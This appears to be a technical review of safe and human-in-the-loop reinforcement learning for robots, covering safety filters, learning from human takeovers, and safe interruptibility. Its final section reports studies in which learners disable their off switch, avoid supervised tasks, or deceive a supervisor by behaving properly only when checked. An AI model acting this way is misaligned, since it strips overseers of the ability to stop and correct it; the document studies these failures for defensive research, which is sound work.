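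Blending also reduces exploration, the random variation that a learner adds to its actions to discover better ones. It multiplies the variance of the executed action by (1 − λ)², which leaves about 39% and 85% of the usual variance in the two cases above. A robot near the edge is therefore less likely to cross it by accident. The learning signal through the policy's action is multiplied by only 1 − λ, so it shrinks less, to about 62% and 92%. At the edge, λ is 1 and both the variance and the learning signal disappear, as they do in any hard override.

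The researchers used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood glucose with insulin, flying a drone to a target, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. They trained each method five times per task. Hard switching used the Simplex architecture, with the same safety controller as *AutoSafe*. The table gives the average return, where higher is better, with the average number of safety violations in brackets.

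| Task | No safety controller | Hard switching | *AutoSafe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 (74.4) | 384.5 (0) | 477.7 (0) |
| Glucose | −155.0 (24.4) | −124.0 (0) | −131.2 (0) |
| Drone | 0.6 (2,437.2) | 17.5 (50.0) | 740.8 (0) |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 (1,895.6) | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 2,015.2 (0) |

*AutoSafe* did much better than hard switching on the drone and clearly better on the cart-pole. Hard switching was slightly better at controlling glucose. The difference on the four-legged robot is too small to mean much, since returns varied by several hundred points between runs.

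The cart-pole is the only task where hard switching did worse than having no safety controller. On the drone, learning also failed without overrides, so the large gap between *AutoSafe* and hard switching shows that *AutoSafe* helped, but not that hard switching caused the failure. The safety controller alone scored about 10 on the drone, which shows that the hard-switching policy learned very little there.

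The results also depend on the threshold, the safety margin at which a full override begins. The drone and four-legged robot figures in the table are for a threshold of 0.5. On the drone, *AutoSafe* also scored far higher than hard switching at thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. On the four-legged robot, *AutoSafe* scored 3,484.7 to hard switching's 1,558.6 at a threshold of 0, but 1,479.2 to its 1,969.6 at 0.75. Neither method broke a safety limit on that robot at 0.75, so hard switching was the better choice at that setting.

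In another test, Cao and colleagues varied how much the policy's goal conflicted with the safety controller's. The controller always steered the cart toward 0, while the policy had to reach 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. Under hard switching, interventions became less frequent at first, but with targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, around the time the critic's error rose sharply. This suggests a feedback loop in which overrides make the critic less accurate, the policy stops improving, and more overrides follow. With *AutoSafe*, λ kept falling gradually. The system also learned a higher p when the conflict was stronger, which left more control to the policy.

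The researchers then trained *AutoSafe* three times on a physical cart-pole. The policy improved and λ fell, which shows that the method can work on real hardware, but they don't report a comparison with hard switching there.

These experiments don't show which feature of *AutoSafe* caused the improvement. It intervenes earlier, explores less near the edge and lets more of the learning signal through. Much of the improvement might come simply from fewer full overrides.

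They also don't show that guidance is enough by itself, because *AutoSafe* keeps a hard override at the edge of the safe region. Two other tested methods had no such override. *AdaLam* adjusts the blend to improve performance, and *Residual* adds a learned correction to the safety controller's action. On the cart-pole, *AdaLam* scored 473.7 and *Residual* scored 477.6, about as well as *AutoSafe*, but they averaged 39.8 and 16.4 violations. On the drone, *AdaLam* averaged 47,149.6 violations and *Residual* averaged 1,258.8.

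Cao and colleagues were testing their own method, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. They also acknowledge that more tuning might have improved one of the competing filters, which moves each unsafe action to a safe one nearby. A human supervisor couldn't directly replace the safety controller, which supplies a calibrated safety margin 50 times a second.

### Differentiable safety filters

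Another approach keeps the strict safety limit but lets training calculate how the filter's output depends on the policy's action. *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) explains that "differentiable" means *backpropagation* can pass through the filter. Backpropagation is the calculation that traces an outcome back to the parameters that affected it.

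However, passing through the filter doesn't guarantee that a useful signal reaches the policy. With the speed cap, the robot moves at 1 metre per second whether the policy outputs 2 or 5. A small change in the policy's output speed doesn't change the robot's speed, so the signal about speed is exactly zero. Unlike the problem of the flat critic, this one remains even when the critic is inaccurate.

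Markgraf and colleagues compared a differentiable filter with the simpler method of treating the filter as part of the environment. They proved that the two methods give identical results for one class of algorithms, in which the policy samples actions from a distribution and the critic rates only states. They also tested both methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. For an algorithm with a deterministic policy, the differentiable filter did clearly worse on three tasks and slightly better on the pendulum, and several of its runs never converged.

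Penalizing the distance between the intended and executed actions largely fixed this. With a squared-distance penalty and a cap of 1, the penalty is 16 for an intended action of 5 but only 1 for an intended action of 2, so training pushes the policy to slow down. With a suitable penalty, the differentiable filter did at least as well as the simpler method on all four tasks, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

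Which form of penalty works best depends on whether the best actions lie near the edge of the safe set. A penalty on each action alone can push the policy only to that edge. Markgraf and colleagues trained a second critic to predict future penalties, and this critic can guide the policy further inside the set. It worked better for balancing and energy management, where good performance and safety mostly coincide. The simpler penalty worked better for steering around obstacles, where the fastest route runs close to them.

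*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) called the effect of safety layers on gradients and convergence an open problem. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) proved convergence for one training method that uses an approximate gradient, which takes less compute. It describes this as the first such proof, to its authors' knowledge, for policies trained with this kind of safety layer inside. The method assumes a known model of the system's motion, which many robot learners don't have.

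A human override is still not differentiable, because nobody can calculate how the person's command would have changed if the policy had output a slightly different action. For a blend with a known λ, the training algorithm can at least calculate the direct effect of the policy's share.

### When overriding doesn't hurt learning

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that training that included overrides could be much faster. Their full method combined the filter with safe starting positions and penalties for corrections. It reached 80% of its final return in a tenth as many steps as standard training, and it broke the safety limits in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for standard training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but that matters less on a real drone, where crashes are expensive. In tests on a real drone, policies trained this way scored up to 316.1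 out of 375. Standard training scored 263.5 with no penalties and 311.7 with a penalty for breaking the limits, so the filter's advantage over this simpler remedy was small.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter doesn't lower the best return that a safe policy can achieve. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the system to a state from which it might be unable to avoid failure. It therefore never changes the actions of the best safe policy, which achieves the same return with or without the filter. Every other policy also produces only safe actions under the filter, so none can achieve a higher return.

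The proof also shows that an algorithm guaranteed to converge without the filter will converge with it. But popular actor-critic methods often lack such a guarantee, and the proof doesn't establish how long training will take. The filter must also behave the same way every time. A person who stops a robot arm whenever it moves faster than she likes may rule out fast but safe motions, which lowers the best return the policy can achieve.

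Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car and imperfect, learned filters that replaced unsafe actions with a fallback controller's. They used soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm Cao and colleagues used, and trained each method five times. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars, or drive around a circle without hitting the surrounding walls. On both tasks, the filtered policies did at least as well as those trained without a filter. One filter prevented every violation, and on the circle task it led to faster learning and a higher final return.

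Hard overrides therefore don't always damage an actor-critic learner. Whether they do may depend on how often the fallback controller opposes the task. The circle was inside the walls, so the car could drive along it without triggering the filter. In Cao and colleagues' goal-conflict test, the safety controller pulled the cart away from two of the three targets, and the number of interventions stopped falling only for those two.

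## What should a policy learn from a takeover?

A policy can learn from a takeover what the person did and that she thought something was going wrong. Copying her actions works well when she is much better at the task than the policy. When her corrections are clumsy, methods that treat them as hints have usually worked better, although most of the evidence comes from the methods' developers.

### Why takeovers are useful data

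As described in the first section, a small error can take a policy trained only on demonstrations into states that no demonstrator visited, where it is likely to make more errors. Researchers call this *covariate shift* because the states the policy encounters when it runs differ from those in its training data.

When a robot can't recover from mistakes, the time it spends off course grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step. If it never recovers, it spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the time off course. If it always recovers after one step, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

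*DAgger*, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, teaches recovery by collecting data while the policy runs. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) sets out the loop:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run it, with either the policy or a person choosing each action.
3. Record what the person would do in the states that come up.
4. Add these records to the demonstrations, and retrain on everything at regular intervals.

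If the policy tends to drift to the left of a cup, the new data will show what to do from there.

In the original DAgger method, the person labels actions without being fully in control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this can be unsafe and can make the labels worse, because the machine seems to respond late to the person's commands. In their version, the person takes full control whenever they intervene, and the policy learns from what they do. It outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation on a simulated and a real driving task, although the real task was only to drive along a straight road.

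In all the methods below, a person can stop the policy or replace its action. The methods differ in how closely the policy must then learn to match the person's actions, so a hard override during operation can still be used as soft guidance in training.

### Copying the person's actions

HG-DAgger is the strictest. For every step that the person controlled, training reduces

−log π(a_h | s),

where a_h is her action and π(a_h | s) is the probability that the policy would have chosen it. This quantity is 2.3 if the policy gives her action a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 if it gives it 0.9. Training therefore makes her action more likely, whether or not it was a good one.

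HG-DAgger does not use the policy's own successful steps or the information in the person's decision to intervene. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a policy trained this way can learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them.

*Sirius*, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), copies the policy's steps as well as the person's, but gives each step a weight w. Training reduces

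−w × log π(a | s),

where a is the action that the robot executed. The weights approximate how much a person would trust each part of the data. They can also stop rare corrections from getting lost. If corrections make up 5% of the steps, for example, weighting them 19 times as heavily as the rest makes them half of the training signal.

*ARMADA* (2025) compared Sirius with its own method, which detects failures automatically and rewinds the robot. Over three rounds, the share of time under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with *ARMADA* and 8.8 with Sirius. But *ARMADA* started from a higher share, because its rewinding required more human control in the first round, and so had more room for reduction.

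Another way to use the policy's own steps is to label them. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) label each 50-step stretch as human or policy and drop stretches that mix the two. They train one policy to imitate both kinds, with the label as an extra input. When the robot runs by itself, they always set the label to "human".

Gu and colleagues tested the labels on a task in which a robot picked up a screwdriver bit and inserted it into a holder. People had controlled only 3.7% of the recorded steps. Over 20 attempts, the policy completed 80% of the task's stages on average, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% when the new data included only the stretches people controlled. The policy's own steps therefore seem useful for training if they are labeled separately from the person's. This is one task, though, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to see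 how much the results vary.

### Using corrections to estimate value

HIL-SERL doesn't require the policy to copy anyone. It stores the person's actions in the replay buffer as ordinary experience, and the critic learns from them in the usual way. Each update moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) toward

r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and γ (gamma) is the discount on future reward. Training then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates, so a person's action has a lasting influence only if it leads to reward.

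This lets the policy outperform its teacher, but learning can be slow. A good correction looks no better than any other action until the robot succeeds and the value of that success spreads back through the critic. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise training on two simulated tasks, HIL-SERL learned neither task within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps available.

*PVP*, short for proxy value propagation, gives corrections a high value immediately. In the version that Peng and colleagues built for mobile robots, each step under human control moves

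Q(s, person's action) toward +1, and

Q(s, policy's action) toward −1.

The ordinary critic update, with the reward set to zero, then spreads these values to other steps, so nobody has to write a reward function. The mobile-robot version also adds HG-DAgger's copying term, which makes it follow the person more closely than the original PVP does.

Peng and colleagues trained a wheeled delivery robot to travel along a corridor using camera images. Training took less than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. Each test had 20 trials. The robot avoided people walking around it in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for a policy that imitated the same amount of human demonstration. When a person suddenly appeared, the robot stopped correctly in every trial, compared with 60% for the imitating policy. A four-legged robot trained to follow a person handled all 20 sharp turns, which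 never came up in training, while the imitating policy failed every time.

These results show the benefit of collecting corrections while the policy runs. But the only comparison on real robots was with ordinary demonstrations, so the results don't show that PVP's values are better than simple copying, and HG-DAgger might have done just as well.

### Treating a correction as a preference

*OHP-RL* stores both the person's action and the action that she overrode. It combines ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra term that training tries to reduce:

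β × (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action).

Both distances are measured from the action that the policy would choose now, and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the policy steered 10° left (−10°) and the person corrected this to 20° right (+20°). If the policy now steers straight ahead, it is 20° from the person's action and 10° from its own earlier one, so the difference is 10. At +20°, the difference falls to −30. At +30°, the distances are 10 and 40, so the difference is still −30. The preference therefore pushes the policy to the right until it matches the person, but doesn't stop it from going further, so the reward has to determine whether it does.

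A learned gate sets β for each state. In states where people have intervened, its target is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−A)),

where A is the critic's estimate for the person's action minus its estimate for the policy's current action. If these estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, the target is 0.62. If they are the other way round, it is 0.38, so the person keeps a good deal of influence even when the critic rates her action much lower. A separate term pushes β toward zero in states where the policy was acting by itself.

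In tests of the method, a robot arm had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded without help. SILRI, one of the methods compared, keeps the policy close to a second policy that copies the corrections.

| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP (modified) | 100% | 32% | 34% |
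| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| *OHP-RL* | 100% | 70% | 68% |

*OHP-RL* clearly did best on the ball, but it did only about as well as SILRI on the sandbag. The paper doesn't report how many trials these percentages come from.

On the bell task, fixing β at 0.5 everywhere reduced success to 76%. When the gate's target was a constant 0.5 in the intervention states, success stayed at 100%, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Applying the guidance in the right places therefore seems to matter more for success than using the critic to adjust its strength. Without reinforcement learning, success fell to 34%, so the preferences weren't enough by themselves.

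Another test used coarser corrections, in which the person moved the arm away from danger but not close to a good path for the sandbag. Success fell from 66% to 30% with SILRI, but only from 68% to 52% with *OHP-RL*. This fits the steering example, because a preference can give the policy a useful direction even when the person's exact action isn't worth copying.

### Learning only from the interruption

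RLIF, a method that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, learns from a person's decision to intervene. The reward is −1 when an action triggers an intervention and 0 otherwise. The method can work even if the person's own actions are poor, as long as she intervenes at informative moments.

A policy trained to avoid interventions can do so without doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander and an automatic supervisor that stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF avoided these stops by staying away from the ground.

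Their alternative, *RIFT*, needs only an emergency stop and a starting policy, π₀, that already knows something about the task. Training penalises stops, but it also penalises the policy for moving away from π₀. For a single decision, the best policy under this rule is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a) / ω),

where φ(a) is the probability that action a triggers a stop, and ω sets how closely the policy must stay to π₀. This is the reweighting formula from the section on steering, with a penalty for stops in place of a score for what the person wants.

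Suppose π₀ makes the lander descend fast with probability 0.6, descend slowly with 0.3 and hover with 0.1. Only the fast descent triggers a stop, and ω is 0.5. The new probabilities are about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. Descending slowly is still three times as likely as hovering, because neither triggers a stop. RLIF has no starting preference between the two, so it treats them as equally good.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT makes stops less frequent, unless π₀ already triggers as few as possible. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy under the rule and can choose from every possible policy, including ones that act partly at random. It also assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action, which isn't true when people wait for progress to stall.

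The guarantee doesn't cover task success, which depends on the starting policy, π₀. When Pronovost and colleagues started with a policy that had learned only to avoid stops, it succeeded nearly 50% of the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

With a better starting policy, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of attempts, compared with 62% for RLIF. When every stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF only 1%. RIFT also succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop. False alarms did more harm, because they cut short attempts that were going well. When a typical successful attempt had a 99% chance of an unnecessary stop, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time, about the same as RLIF. All the supervisors in these experiments were automatic, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with human supervisors.

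### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

*Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, adds a small bonus to the reward for every step a person controlled. The bonus encourages the policy to try what the person did, but the policy can still settle on something better.

With an ordinary critic, the bonus would also reward the mistake that made her step in. Suppose a robot pushes a can toward the edge of a table, and on the next step the person moves the arm back. The bonus is 0.5, the discount γ is 0.9, and neither step earns any reward from the task. The correction is worth 0.5. If the policy has learned to make the same correction, the critic values the push at

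0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The policy would then have a reason to push cans toward the edge so that it could collect the bonus for moving away again.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics. The task critic learns only from the task's reward, and each update moves its estimate toward

r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).

The optimistic critic moves toward

r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).

The second formula includes the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic for all later steps. In the example, the optimistic critic's value is 0.5 for the correction and 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the push, so the bonus does not raise the value of the mistake.

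Training improves the policy using the optimistic critic and a copying term like HG-DAgger's, which has a weight of 0.1. The bonus matters less over time because the policy's own steps come to outnumber the corrected ones in the buffer.

The bonus in the simulated experiments was only 0.025, but it applies at every step of a takeover, and a takeover usually lasts many steps. With the experiments' discount of 0.99, a 20-step takeover could add about 0.45 to a single critic's estimate for the mistake just before it, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the whole task.

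Teegavarapu and colleagues tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. Success stayed about the same with two critics, but fell at the higher bonuses with one. In a simple grid world, the single critic overvalued every square the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck.

Using two critics doesn't solve every problem with assigning credit. A neural network may still spread some of the bonus to actions that resemble the corrections. The task critic can also overvalue a mistake if the person's rescue leads to a real success, as in the previous section's example of the knocked-over cup.

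PVP may have a weakness similar to the single critic's. It gives the overridden action a value of −1, but the action one step earlier leads to a state where the person's action has a value of +1. The ordinary critic update then gives that earlier action a high value, even if it caused the trouble.

### How well Q-OIL performed

The hardest tests of Q-OIL used a two-armed robot. One task was to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and put the bottle in. The other was to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour the beans into a beaker. The robot started with a large pretrained policy, adapted to each task with 25 demonstrations. This policy then stayed fixed while a smaller one learned to adjust the large policy's actions.

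The comparison was with the strongest of the other methods, which combined reinforcement learning with copying. That method is Q-OIL with a bonus of zero, so the comparison tests the bonus fairly directly.

| Task | Trials per method | Success, no bonus | Success, Q-OIL | Human control in training, no bonus | Human control in training, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
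| Coffee pouring | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The difference on bag assembly is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, but the difference on coffee pouring, seven successes against three, could easily be. Both comparisons also seem to rest on one training run per method, so some of the difference may come from variation between training runs. Both methods did much better than the original policy on the first part of each task, and Q-OIL's advantage was in finishing the tasks.

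On three tasks with a single arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of the training, and each test had 10 to 20 attempts. Q-OIL also did best in the simulated experiment with four supervisors, where HG-DAgger learned something useful but RLIF and HIL-SERL did not.

### Separating good corrections from bad ones

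A different approach is to estimate which parts of a takeover were good. *ROVE* does this for humanoid robots, whose operators often hesitate just after taking over. It divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, which begins when she starts making clear progress.

The policy loses 1 point for every ordinary step and 500 for a failure. In a takeover, the 500-point penalty comes at the end of the adaptation stage, so the hesitant movements in that stage count as part of the failure rather than the recovery.

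*ROVE* then estimates the value of each state optimistically. When a result is better than the current estimate, the error gets a weight of 0.7, and when it is worse, the error gets 0.3. Suppose half of the attempts from some state score −100 and the other half score −200. An ordinary average would be −150, but the optimistic estimate is −130. This keeps a state from being valued too low because of many clumsy attempts when a good recovery is possible.

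Finally, *ROVE* calculates how much each short stretch of actions improved on the estimate and labels the top 30% as good. The policy learns from all the stretches and their labels, and the system steers it toward "good" when the robot runs. This resembles Gu and colleagues' method, but the labels depend on the estimated quality of the actions rather than on who performed them.

Over three rounds of training, *ROVE* raised success at erasing a whiteboard from 45% to 80% (20 trials per policy) and at putting bread in a toaster from 56.7% to 86.7% (30 trials). HG-DAgger, which learned from the same kind of takeovers, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated. Unlike HG-DAgger, *ROVE* also learned from 180 videos of people for each task, so its lead doesn't come entirely from how it handled corrections. But the videos can't explain why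 HG-DAgger did worse than the demonstration-only policy.

The evidence for where to put the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover gave 50% success on the whiteboard, compared with 80% for the full method. But that version also estimated values over longer stretches of actions, which alone reduced success to 65%. Moving the penalty therefore accounts for the drop from 13 successes to 10 in 20 trials.

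*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* uses a simpler rule. For each state in the buffer, the critic scores the stored action and the policy's current choice. If the stored action scores higher, the policy learns to imitate it. Otherwise the target is the policy's own action and the update changes almost nothing, so a bad correction has little effect as long as the critic scores it lower.

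This critic learns from the total reward observed after each action, so it too may overvalue a mistake that ended in a rescue, and the policy could then copy the mistake.

On a task of picking up and inserting a USB plug, the method reached 99% success after 30 minutes of training, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. These figures need confirmation because the paper doesn't report the number of trials or test the parts of the method separately. Its success rates for all six methods on the real robot are also identical to those on a simulated peg-insertion task, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

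### When copying is enough

Copying's main advantage is that it needs neither a critic nor a reward. Gu and colleagues argue that a record of success or failure isn't enough to judge long sequences of actions reliably, and that critics make training more complicated and less stable. Their robot's attempts, the takeovers and the training together took less than an hour per task, although they used eight high-end processors. Tang and Zhi's robots also improved a great deal after retraining on corrections.

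Copying a supervisor's corrections works best when the corrections are excellent. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of a simulated supervisor on three tasks. When the supervisor always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead grew as the supervisor got worse, and was largest when the supervisor succeeded only about half the time.

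Real corrections can be poor, and even good ones may follow a different strategy from the policy's, as discussed in the section on judging interventions. Copying a different strategy may leave the policy switching between the two, whereas a reward-based method lets it keep its own if that works.

However, the comparisons may exaggerate the weakness of copying, because they usually use HG-DAgger to represent it, and HG-DAgger discards the data from everything the policy did well. Newer methods such as Gu and colleagues' keep that data, but nobody seems to have compared them with Q-OIL or *OHP-RL* on a real robot.

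Many value-based methods also copy the supervisor a little. The copying term in Q-OIL made learning faster and more consistent on the longer of the two simulated tasks that people supervised, and Peng and colleagues' method includes one too. Designers often have to decide how much weight to give this term. A sensible way would be to measure how often the supervisor and the policy each succeed from the awkward positions in which takeovers begin. If she nearly always succeeds and the policy rarely does, copying her closely carries little risk. Her success rate on the whole task could be misleading, because even *ROVE*'s highly skilled operators struggled just after taking over.

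## Can a policy learn to avoid being interrupted?

A policy can learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward and its training method accounts for the lost reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that some standard methods ignore this lost reward, at least for small, idealised learners. Ignoring it is useful when people need a reliable way to stop the system, but can be a drawback in robot learning, where people often intervene because they want the policy to change.

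"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying earns more reward because it matters more. But it often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it back inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although its designers still want it to carry boxes.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

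Suppose staying inside earns 0.8. If the robot goes outside, it earns 1.0 for carrying a box and 0 if a person makes it return, which happens half the time. There is no discount on future reward. (The original example pays 0.6 for staying inside, which leads to the same result.)

Q-learning and Sarsa are two simple reinforcement-learning methods that store a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When the robot goes outside, each method moves the value of that choice toward a target:

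- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(outside, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + Q(outside, the action executed next)

Here r is the reward for the step through the door, which is 0. Once the robot has tried both actions outside, its table gives 1.0 for carrying and 0 for returning. Q-learning always uses the higher value, so going outside is worth 0 + 1.0 = 1.0, and the robot goes. Sarsa's target is 1.0 on half the trips and 0 on the other half, so the value of going outside settles around 0.5 and the robot stays in. It would stay in whenever people stopped more than 20% of its trips.

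The second term causes the whole difference, because only Sarsa's version of it depends on how often a person intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a variant called Safe-Sarsa, which replaces the executed action in that term with one drawn from the policy. With this change, going outside is worth 1.0 again.

Because the Q-learning robot ignores the interruptions, it gets an average reward of 0.5 per trip, when it could have got 0.8 by sorting boxes. Sarsa has correctly learned how to get the most reward while the interruptions last, but the designers don't want it to learn this.

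The result also depends on which action the learner records after an override. Q-learning stays unbiased here because it records "return" when a person forces the robot to return. If it recorded the intended action, "carry", half of the "carry" entries would have a reward of 0. The estimated value of carrying would then be only 0.5, and the Q-learning robot would stay inside too.

### What the proof requires

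Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruptible policy with this formula:

probability of action a = θ × I(s) × π_int(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, π_int is the policy the robot follows during one, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. The formula weights each policy by the probability that it selects the action, so each executed action comes entirely from one policy and is not a blend of the two.

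A policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_int, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while π still learns to do what would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa meet this definition, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable from every other, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades to zero. Interruptions can prevent it from trying some actions often enough. If a person stopped every trip outside, the robot would never carry a box or find out that carrying is worth 1.0.

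This is why θ starts below 1. One schedule that works sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so the stop button works 90% of the time on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th. Another sets θ to 1 − 1/ln t after t steps, so the button works 93% of the time after a million steps and reaches 99% only after about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller numerator in either fraction makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration.

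Few people would accept a stop button that sometimes does nothing. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. The warehouse robot's button could work every time, because the robot can still explore on dry days.

### When several policies learn together

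El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the first car and often takes control to brake. Bob rides in the car behind and never intervenes. When Bob's car is very close, Adam fears a collision and doesn't brake. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car gets more reward by following too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam can still take full control of his car, but he no longer dares to brake, even on snow.

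Bob's car has learned from interruptions to a different car, so making each car safely interruptible by itself doesn't solve the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a definition of safe interruptibility for groups of learners. Interruptions must leave the learners able to explore everything and not affect what a learner concludes from a given state and action.

Whether a group meets this definition depends on what each agent can observe. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Both normally choose 0, but an operator forces the second to choose 1 half the time. If the first agent tracks only its own actions, its estimated value of choosing 0 falls from 1 to 0.5. If it tracks both agents' actions, it learns a value of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the interruptions change neither. But the number of joint actions to track grows quickly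 with the number of agents, and five agents with ten actions each have 100,000.

The less demanding solution is to tell every learner when any of them is interrupted, and discard those steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works if the chance of an interruption depends only on the current state and actions, not on what would have happened next.

Human interruptions often break that condition. Suppose the warehouse robot can't detect rain, and carrying a box in the rain ruins the box, for a reward of −1.0. People stop every wet trip, so the robot carries boxes only on dry days and values carrying at 1.0. Without supervision, carrying would average 0, well below the 0.8 for staying inside. Neither discarding the interrupted trips nor using Q-learning prevents the robot from carrying boxes into the rain once people stop supervising it.

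### Which algorithms adapt to interruptions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the problem more generally. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, specifies the states, actions, rewards and probability of each next state. It assumes that the system executes whatever action the policy chooses. The paper's *modified-action* version adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s under policy π. This function can represent a takeover, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

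One experiment tested four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

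| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 3 |

Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that get the most reward. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result.

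Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounted for interruptions to its later actions but not to its current one, so it avoided the supervised task without learning to behave properly in it. Evolution strategies found the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are the best here because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

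Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the quantity that training optimises, not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores them.

An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores interruptions, but it also ignores damage to itself. Two small grid worlds illustrate this. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

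Designers can sometimes get Q-learning to handle both cases correctly by recording actions differently in each. If the learner records its intended actions after drinking the whisky, it treats the resulting randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the executed actions during interruptions, it ignores the interruptions. But someone has to decide in advance which changes to its behavior the learner should avoid and which it should ignore.

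An agent also can't learn from interruptions that never occur in training. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent trained without interruptions earned 9,967 points in a trial. When people then pressed its stop button 50 times, it earned 5,655 points but never disabled the button. This approach doesn't work for a policy that keeps learning while people supervise it.

### Evidence from deep learning

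Few studies have directly tested whether neural-network policies learn to avoid interruptions. In one clear case, Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lander to avoid stops, and it stayed away from the ground. However, the lander was rewarded only for avoiding stops, so this result doesn't show how often the behaviour appears as a side effect.

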